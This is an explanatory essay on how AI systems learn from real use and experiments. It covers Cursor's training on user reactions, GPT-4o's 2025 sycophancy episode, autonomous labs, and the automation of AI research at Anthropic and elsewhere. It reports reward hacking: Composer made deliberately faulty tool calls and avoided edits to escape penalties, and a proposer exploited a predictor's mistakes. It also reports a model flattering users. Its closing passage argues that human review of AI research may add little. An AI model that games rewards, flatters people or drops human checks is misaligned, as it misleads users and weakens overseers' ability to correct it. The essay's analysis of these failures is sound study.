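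With a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. With a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The model never has to output the probability, because training favours whichever choice received more reward. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

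The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to its suggestions. This took between one and a half and two hours in 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 75 to 54. By this count, most of the gain came from withholding suggestions that were likely to be wrong. Programmers would notice the difference, but it is little evidence about whether user feedback can teach a model to write better code.

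Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Its developers had started from an open model and trained it in simulations of users' computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that these simulations have to be accurate because the model can sometimes detect that the computer is fake. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they train on real users mainly because the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer.

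In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with Composer, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs tests to make sure the new version isn't worse, and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the amount of Composer's editing that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these modest gains itself, and didn't compare them with what the same amount of practice in simulation would have achieved.

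Composer also learned to increase its reward without helping users. It calls tools to do things like read files. Cursor had been discarding examples with faulty tool calls, so the model learned to make faulty calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting faulty calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

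Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get something done will notice when a model avoids the work, whereas in a simulated test the model simply gets a higher score. To correct the reward, engineers still had to spot each pattern in the users' complaints and decide what the model should have done instead.

Javed counts both Cursor models as examples of continual learning but considers the method inefficient. One user's reactions are too noisy to train on, so Cursor combines the reactions of many people into each update. Other users' preferences can therefore outweigh a programmer's unusual ones.

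### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes at once. One of them, described in a passage that Willison quotes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

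This can happen even if the original reward stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight given to user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
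| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The honest reply earns a higher total reward until ratings make up about 29% of it. Above that share, training pushes the model towards flattery, although the primary reward is still higher for the honest reply.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after favourable results from A/B tests, which compare different users' reactions to different versions. Like the ratings, these tests measured users' approval, which won't reveal the problem if users like being flattered. The testers were a more independent check, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery.

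In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who rates advice right after reading it can't yet know whether it was good. By Silver and Sutton's standard, such a rating is closer to a prejudgement of the advice than a measure of its consequences, although they list "likes" among possible grounded signals. A rating six months after the user followed the advice would be a better measure of its quality, but few users would return to give one, and by then many other things would have affected the result.

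The episode shows that approval can rise while quality falls. It doesn't prove that ratings alone make a model flattering, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ratings seem safer for finding faults than as a score to maximise. Users also helped to expose the problem by complaining in their own words, which gave OpenAI information that the ratings hadn't captured.

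### How much another user adds

A product with more users collects more data, which may make it better and attract still more users. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2021) examines this loop, treating data as a by-product of sales that helps firms make better predictions. In the model, the loop can help a firm grow quickly at first. But prediction errors can't fall below zero, so returns eventually diminish, and accumulating data can't sustain growth on its own.

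The statistics of averages give a simple example. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer a new style of answer, the true share is 50%, and each user gives one independent opinion. The typical error of the estimate (its standard error) is

*typical error = 0.5 / √(number of users)*

| Users | Typical error | Extra users needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | 30,000 |
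| 40,000 | 0.25 | 120,000 |
| 160,000 | 0.125 | 480,000 |

Because the error falls with the square root of the number of observations, halving it takes four times as many users. A company with a quarter of its rival's users has an error only twice as large, which hardly matters when both errors are tiny.

A larger volume of requests matters much more for rare situations. At 400 million requests a day, a situation that arises once in a million requests comes up 400 times, so an estimate from that day's data has a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. A rival with 100 million requests sees the situation 100 times, and its typical error is 5 points. If the situation is a hundred times rarer still, the larger company has four observations a day and the smaller one has one. Data from use can therefore remain valuable long after a company has learned what most people want.

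More users don't help when the measurement is biased. If flattery adds five points to an answer's approval rating, the average of a billion ratings will still be five points too high. GPT-4o had this kind of problem, and extra ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in a wrong conclusion.

The benefit also depends on whose data improve whose experience. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish learning across users, where a firm pools data from many customers, from learning within a user, where a product adapts to one customer through repeated use. Cursor learns across users. The health assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine would learn mostly within one user, and data from a million other customers might not help it much to explain why that person sleeps badly. A competitor would still find it hard to win that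 person over, because its assistant would have to learn about them from the beginning.

### Self-driving cars

A bad suggestion takes a second or two of a programmer's time, so Cursor can release a barely tested model to many users and learn from their rejections. A car company can't learn from its cars' mistakes this way. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses self-driving cars as an example of how safety limits the speed of learning from use. A company needs experience on the road to make its cars safer, but the cars have to be fairly safe before it can put many of them on the road. Each round of learning therefore allows only a limited expansion, which provides the data for the next round.

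Each round of testing takes longer because serious accidents are rare. Human drivers in America have a fatal crash about once in every 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was no more dangerous. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, that would take 100 cars 60 years, or 3,000 cars two years. Companies can learn sooner from minor collisions and near misses, but they have to assume that fewer of these will mean fewer deaths.

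Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. The need for caution delayed the technology for years, but Waymo expanded faster once its cars had a long safety record. This supports the claim that depending on real-world data slows progress, but not the claim that it prevents progress.

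Simulation can shorten some of the rounds. Sonya Huang, the Sequoia partner who interviewed Sutton and Javed, said many of the newest self-driving companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adapt them to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and had surely revised them several times after finding differences from real driving. He would rather the agent build its own simulator and correct it from its own experience. A car that did so could practise millions of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but it would still have to drive on real roads to find out where its simulator was wrong.

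## Learning from physical experiments

A self-driving car collects data whenever it drives. But in most of science, somebody has to set up an experiment to get each measurement, which takes skilled people, expensive equipment and time. AI systems can already analyse the results and suggest what to measure next. Researchers disagree about how many of these measurements AI could make unnecessary.

### The perpetual motion machine

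Scientists with too little data often hope that a model can generate more. Jennifer Listgarten (2024), in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*, compares this hope to building a machine that runs forever on its own energy. The data processing inequality means, in everyday terms, that a model gains no new information if it generates data and then trains on them directly with the same objective as before.

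Listgarten, who works on machine learning and biology at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts some synthetic data, but she asks anyone who proposes using it to explain where the new information comes from. Sometimes it comes from the researcher's own knowledge. Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, for example, so a researcher who knows this can add rotated copies of every known protein structure to the training data. New information can also come from a second model that learned from different data, or from a filter outside the loop that generates the data. But her colleague Alyosha Efros hears a few times a year from doctors who have fewer than 2,000 MRI scans and want a model to generate more. A model trained on those scans alone can't provide new information about patients who aren't in them.

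The shortage is severe in some fields. By Listgarten's count, developers could download nearly 6 billion captioned images from one public collection, while biologists had published only 1,663 structures of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions inside cells.

AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, largely replaced a slow kind of experiment with a calculation. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Listgarten cites a conservative estimate that replacing the whole archive would cost about $20 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. DeepMind also needed measured structures that AlphaFold2 hadn't seen to test its predictions. Listgarten argues that protein structure prediction may have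 been the only problem in biology where DeepMind could have succeeded so well, because few others have a precise definition, plenty of data and a reliable test.

AlphaFold2 trained partly on its own predictions. DeepMind used an early version to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins that had known sequences but no measured structures. It then trained a new version on the more confident predictions and the measured structures. This resembles the self-training methods that filter a language model's answers. But the protein sequences came from living things, so the training still used outside information even though the structures were guesses. Listgarten adds that this technique can only partly make up for missing measurements. Scientists still need more data to predict how proteins move and how their surroundings affect them.

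### A laboratory in a loop

Listgarten thinks AI can help decide what to measure. AI does this in a laboratory loop, where a model proposes an experiment, a robot or technician carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe such a loop between OpenAI's GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

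They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins without growing living cells. The method mixes DNA, which contains the instructions for the protein, with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and various chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a machine can tell from the brightness how much of it a mixture has produced. One round went like this:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, alongside control samples.
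2. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, such as ones using ingredients the laboratory didn't have.
3. Robots combined the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured their brightness.
4. Software converted the brightness into grams of protein per litre and sent the figures to GPT-5.
5. GPT-5 looked for patterns, wrote down its hypotheses in a laboratory notebook, and designed the next plates.

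For the first round, GPT-5 had no example mixtures or earlier results and relied on what it had learned in training. The team completed six rounds in six months and tested 29,527 mixtures. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000.) Between rounds, people changed more than the list of mixtures:

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
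|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted some stock solutions because repeated tests of the same mixture varied too much |
| 2 | 32 | Began buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | Afterwards, changed the DNA design and improved the lysate |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric written by experts |

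The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by another group. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit for the lower cost. A litre of the best mixture cost nearly $400 less than a litre of the earlier recipe, and roughly four-fifths of that saving came from lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. GPT-5 didn't choose how much of either to use, because the robots added the same amounts to every mixture, less than the earlier recipe used. Its main contribution was to find combinations of the other ingredients that gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA. The improved DNA and lysate also helped raise the yield. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had the better materials, the new tools and the earlier paper, so we can't tell from the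 experiment how much each contributed.

Before it saw the paper, the model had suggested several ingredients that turned out to be essential to the previous record. But Smith and colleagues needed people to write the robots' instructions, prepare and load the materials, and test the leading mixtures by hand in larger tubes. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached yields high enough to detect in a standard test, so a recipe for one protein doesn't necessarily work for another.

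In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's Jason Kelly attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data between many hypotheses, rather than to being smarter than scientists. Kelly has an interest in selling robotic experiments, but his explanation fits the study's design. GPT-5 did more of a scientist's work than Listgarten expected of chatbots any time soon, but it used tens of thousands of new measurements, which she said scientific progress would require.

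Models may need fewer measurements in a field where earlier scientists have collected a lot of data. In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude could design proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that over 20% of the designs from each of two models worked, with little human involvement after the first prompt. Most of the 15 targets were standard ones that researchers had studied extensively. Even so, the success rate varied from 90% for some targets to zero for others, and Anthropic needed laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

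### Who discovered the enzyme system

Existing measurements can also contain things that nobody has noticed. Biologists have sequenced so much DNA from the natural world that they can't examine most of it by eye, and their usual programs find only the kinds of pattern they were written to find. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked whether Claude could notice unexpected patterns.

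Researchers told Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20. In the DNA of giant viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. The row resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it, which Anthropic named ART. Follow-up work showed that the viruses copy the row into separate short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

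Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises a New York Times report, says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the related RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had used Claude heavily for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

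In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says it is more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest, though he doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar point. Four of the six people behind the study are senior molecular biologists, and they chose where Claude should look. Yoon and colleagues have transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but they can't show what the model had already learned in training.

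If Anthropic is right, Claude found in a day something that specialists had missed or hadn't yet published. Mestre's account, if correct, means Claude may have had more help than the company says. In either case, Claude relied on measurements that other people had made. The Insider reports that Mestre's group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, and finding out what ART does will take many more. Gustavo Sudre, a professor of AI at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

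### Simulation as a substitute

Scientists can produce data by simulation, without a laboratory, when they know the laws that govern a system and have enough computing power to calculate their consequences. Simulation passes Listgarten's test because the new information comes from the laws of physics. It can also produce very large datasets, such as one she mentions of 38 million calculations on 8,800 porous materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air.

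Even when we know the physical laws, we often can't calculate exactly what they predict. Quantum mechanics describes how the electrons in a molecule behave, but an exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. If we divide space into 10 steps in each of three directions, an electron has 1,000 possible positions. A water molecule has ten electrons, and a full description needs a number for every combination of their positions, or 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ numbers. Chemists therefore use approximations. The 38 million calculations use one called density functional theory, which tracks how densely the electrons fill each region instead of every combination of positions. It takes far less computation and is often accurate enough, but a model trained only on its results will also learn its errors.

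Scientists don't know all the parts of a living cell or how they interact, so their simulations have to leave things out or rely on guesses. Even a real experiment can be misleading when scientists use it to predict the results of a different one. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Someone who judged the six leading mixtures only by their yields in the wells would have ranked this one, the eventual winner, last.

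Measurements can correct a simulation. A common method is to train a model on plentiful simulated results and then train it further on a smaller number of real ones. Another is to train a second model to predict the difference between simulated and real results. Suppose a simulator estimates how strongly 10,000 compounds bind to a protein, and a laboratory measures 50 of them. If the simulator's estimate is about three units too high for all 50, we can subtract three from the other 9,950 estimates and save a great deal of laboratory work. But if the error occurs only in compounds that contain a metal, and none of the 50 does, the correction will fail for the compounds that need it. The measurements have to include cases where the simulator is wrong, and finding them may take more experiments.

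### How much waiting can intelligence save?

Imagine a ten-year research project in which people spend four years waiting for cells to grow, materials to age or patients to respond. The other six years go on planning, analysis, writing and laboratory preparation. If AI does all the other work instantly, the project still takes four years, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general,

*speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)*

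where *w* is the share of time spent waiting and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. With *w* at 40%, making the other work ten times faster already gives a speed-up of 2.2, so there is little left to gain from further improvement. Going beyond 2.5 requires less waiting:

| Change to the project | Waiting | Other work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 1 |
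| Other work ten times faster | 4 years | 0.6 years | 2.2 |
| Other work instant | 4 years | None | 2.5 |
| Other work instant, half the waiting | 2 years | None | 5 |
| Other work instant, a quarter of the waiting | 1 year | None | 10 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. To achieve that roughly tenfold speed-up in a field where waiting takes 40% of the time, AI would have to cut the waiting by three-quarters and do everything else instantly.

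Amodei thinks intelligence can remove much of it by choosing better experiments and inventing better methods. He argues that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, account for much of the progress in biology, and that people could have made some of them years earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR repeats for about 25 years before anyone turned them into an editing tool, and slow experiments don't explain most of that delay. He also expects clinical trials to be faster for drugs that work very well. A trial generally needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large.

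He accepts that some delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to repeat certain experiments in sequence to learn what they can't deduce. People who expect this waiting to dominate can point out that fewer experiments don't always mean less waiting. Suppose a laboratory wants a 90% chance of finding at least one protein that binds to a target. If 1% of its designs work, it must test 230 of them, but if 20% work, 11 are enough. Testing fewer designs saves a lot of money, but a robotic laboratory can test all 230 at once, so the wait may be the same. Only needing fewer *successive* rounds shortens the wait, and a drug meant to prevent heart attacks over five years needs a five-year trial even if the first design is perfect. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as cholesterol, but they first need long trials to show that the sign predicts heart attacks.

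Fields vary widely in how much of an experiment's time is unavoidable. In GPT-5's experiments, each round needed about 20 hours of incubation. If all the plates in a round incubated together, six rounds would need five days, or about 3% of the six months that the work took. The work could therefore have gone more than thirty times faster before the reactions became the limit, though growing bacteria for the lysate would add some unavoidable time. Smarter planning can't remove all of the remaining time, because someone still has to prepare the materials and fix the process. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost without thinking. Until they are, people will have to do some of this work by hand, however quickly a model can plan it.

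## How much human direction remains when AI does AI research

If machines can do any kind of research without people, they should be able to do AI research, because an AI developer already owns everything the experiments require. A laboratory robot still needs someone to load it, but an AI agent can test a change to a training method by editing the code, training a model on the developer's chips and comparing the new score with the old one.

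Several published measures show how close developers have come. They count different things, and most come from companies measuring their own work.

### Counting the work

Anthropic published the most detailed measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, it rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The top three levels matter most here. The description of AL5 comes from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

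| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task | Directs the work closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from start to finish | Gives a high-level prompt and supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area where Claude was fully autonomous. People still closely directed about two-thirds of the work and supervised another quarter.

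To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and separate Claude models then assigned the levels. This is better than having one model rate itself, but the models may all tend to overrate Claude's part. We also can't tell from AI's share of the work who made the important decisions, because a researcher may need ten minutes to choose which of two designs to train for a month, while agents spend days writing the code for it.

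Supervision is largely automatic too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. The software checks for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, so employees may still read much of what their own agents produce.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such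 tasks on their own.

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time, and by August the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* These are hours spent computing and using tools, as *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out, so they include time spent on dead ends and don't measure useful work.

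### Whether research is going faster

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

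In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

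Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

People were still in control of the research METR examined, and most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

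Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. There is good reason to distrust that number. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and had previously found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. When employees reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that AI had sped up their labour by a factor of about 1.55.

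Still, a twelvefold gain in productivity needn't contradict a pace of 1.9. The formula for a research project that consists partly of waiting applies here too. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes only about 1.8 times faster:

*speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85*

Removing human researchers would save little time if the unchanged half is mostly waiting for large training runs to finish, but it could save a lot if that half is mostly waiting for researchers to make decisions. The published figures don't separate these two kinds of waiting.

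Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI rather than extra computing (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in Anthropic's assessment, concluded from that assessment that the company had probably already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold concerns speed, so a company can cross it while people still direct every project.

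### Good engineering, doubtful judgement

Research also requires someone to decide what to try and whether the result means anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

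Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the result fits the companies' own figures, in which agents do most of the work and people still make the decisions.

Chen and colleagues mention another weakness, "scientific amnesia", in which agents do better from one research campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of research methods. A human researcher who has watched ten similar ideas fail is usually more suspicious of the eleventh. An agent needs to learn the same lesson from experiments, and AI experiments cost money.

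### A model that predicts experiments

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ordinary reinforcement learning might need the results of 25,600 training experiments, at a total cost of more than $16 million. Each experiment trains a model with 486 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip.

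Their method replaces nearly all of those experiments with predictions:

1. The proposer, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, reads about a language model that needs improving and the results of earlier attempts. It writes eight proposals, such as a change to the rule that adjusts the parameters during training.
2. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads each proposal along with a file of real experimental results. It predicts how much the change would reduce the trained model's prediction error.
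3. The predicted gain becomes the proposer's reward, with a bonus for unusual ideas and a penalty for repeated or unworkable ones. The group-relative update then makes the better-rated proposals more likely.
4. At three points during training, GPT-6 Astra turns the proposals with the highest predicted gains into code. Computers carry out the experiments, and the measured results go into the file that GPT-6 Sol reads.

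The file began with 100 real results, and the three rounds of experiments added another 100. The proposer wrote nearly 25,000 proposals, so Lin and colleagues ran fewer than one experiment for every hundred proposals. At an average of about $200 per experiment, testing every proposal would have cost nearly $5 million. They spent about $40,000 on experiments and predictions together, or $56,000 including the proposer's training.

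They then tested the proposer in research situations it hadn't trained on, and actually ran every proposal. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, which write one token after another. Gains are reductions in prediction error, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Who proposed the changes | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | 70.4% |
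| Qwen3.8-27B, given 300 past results to read | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, given 300 past results to read | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The trained proposer had by far the highest average gain, and it needed only 200 past results rather than the 300 listed in the table. The average somewhat overstates its advantage, though. When Lin and colleagues compared the proposers in each situation, it beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 51.7% of cases, so a minority of large gains must account for much of its lead. Nearly four in ten of its proposals did harm. But what it had learned carried over to a family of models that the researchers had excluded from its training, where its average gain was more than twice that of GPT-6 Sol.

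The experiments during training were essential. In a comparison run, GPT-6 Sol kept the same 100 results throughout, and its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early on to 37% after 128 training steps, which is worse than chance. With fresh results, it was still right 61% of the time.

This is another case of reward hacking. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that one change to the training of NanoChat, a small open model, would improve it. In the run without fresh experiments, that change's share of the proposals for NanoChat grew from 30% to 79%. In the run with fresh experiments, a test showed that the change made NanoChat worse, and its share fell to 8%.

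The choice of experiments also mattered. Testing the highest-rated proposals gave the average gain of 17.06, while testing the same number of randomly chosen ones gave 10.84. Training makes highly rated proposals more common, so errors in their predictions do the most damage. Because the tests focused on these proposals, 100 new experiments were enough to keep such errors from misdirecting training.

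No person marked any of the proposals. The corrections came from real results produced inside a data centre, and they made up a very small share of the feedback. This is strong evidence that a learner doesn't need a real result for every attempt. It is also evidence that a fixed stock of results isn't enough, because the learner keeps moving to ideas that the stock doesn't cover.

But people had done a good deal beforehand. Lin and colleagues set the tasks, drew the first experiments from a library of known training techniques and chose prediction error as the measure of success. GPT-6 Sol could also draw on whatever it had learned from human writing about AI. The study covers only single proposals for small models trained from scratch, not whole research projects. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing it on a large one would cost more than $200.

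### For and against people in the loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should try to improve AI and human researchers together instead of building AI that improves itself. To that end, they want AI systems that are specifically good at doing research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments. They consider fully autonomous self-improvement dangerous and think it may take a long time to achieve, so they expect collaboration to be safer and faster.

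METR's findings support the claim about speed, at least for 2026, since most of the acceleration it saw came from people working with AI. Anthropic's hiring suggests the same. It increasingly looks for independence and good judgement, and the share of beginners among its technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. The company was growing and reorganising at the time, so AI may not be the only cause.

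But the advantage of collaboration could be temporary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a path from AI that assists the company's researchers to AI that designs its own successor, though the company says it hasn't reached that point and might never. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In some teams, reading everything Claude produces in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. The share of these sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

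Agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session could in principle finish in a fifth of the time. The company would probably save much less time overall, because one employee can run many sessions at once. Agents work six hours for every hour an employee works. If those six hours come from the same sessions and exclude waiting, each employee hour corresponds to about thirty hours of open sessions. Much of the waiting may happen while the employee is handling other sessions or sleeping.

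A better argument for removing people is that an experiment can often settle whether an AI research idea works, so a person's opinion beforehand may add delay without adding much information. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's two studies showed that experts' first impressions can be a poor guide to whether an idea works. Lin and colleagues corrected their predictor's mistakes with measurements, without needing anyone's approval. A reviewer who can no longer read all the code, or follow the reasoning behind it, may approve whatever passes the tests. The human check then takes time but protects against very little, and a competitor who drops it will move faster.

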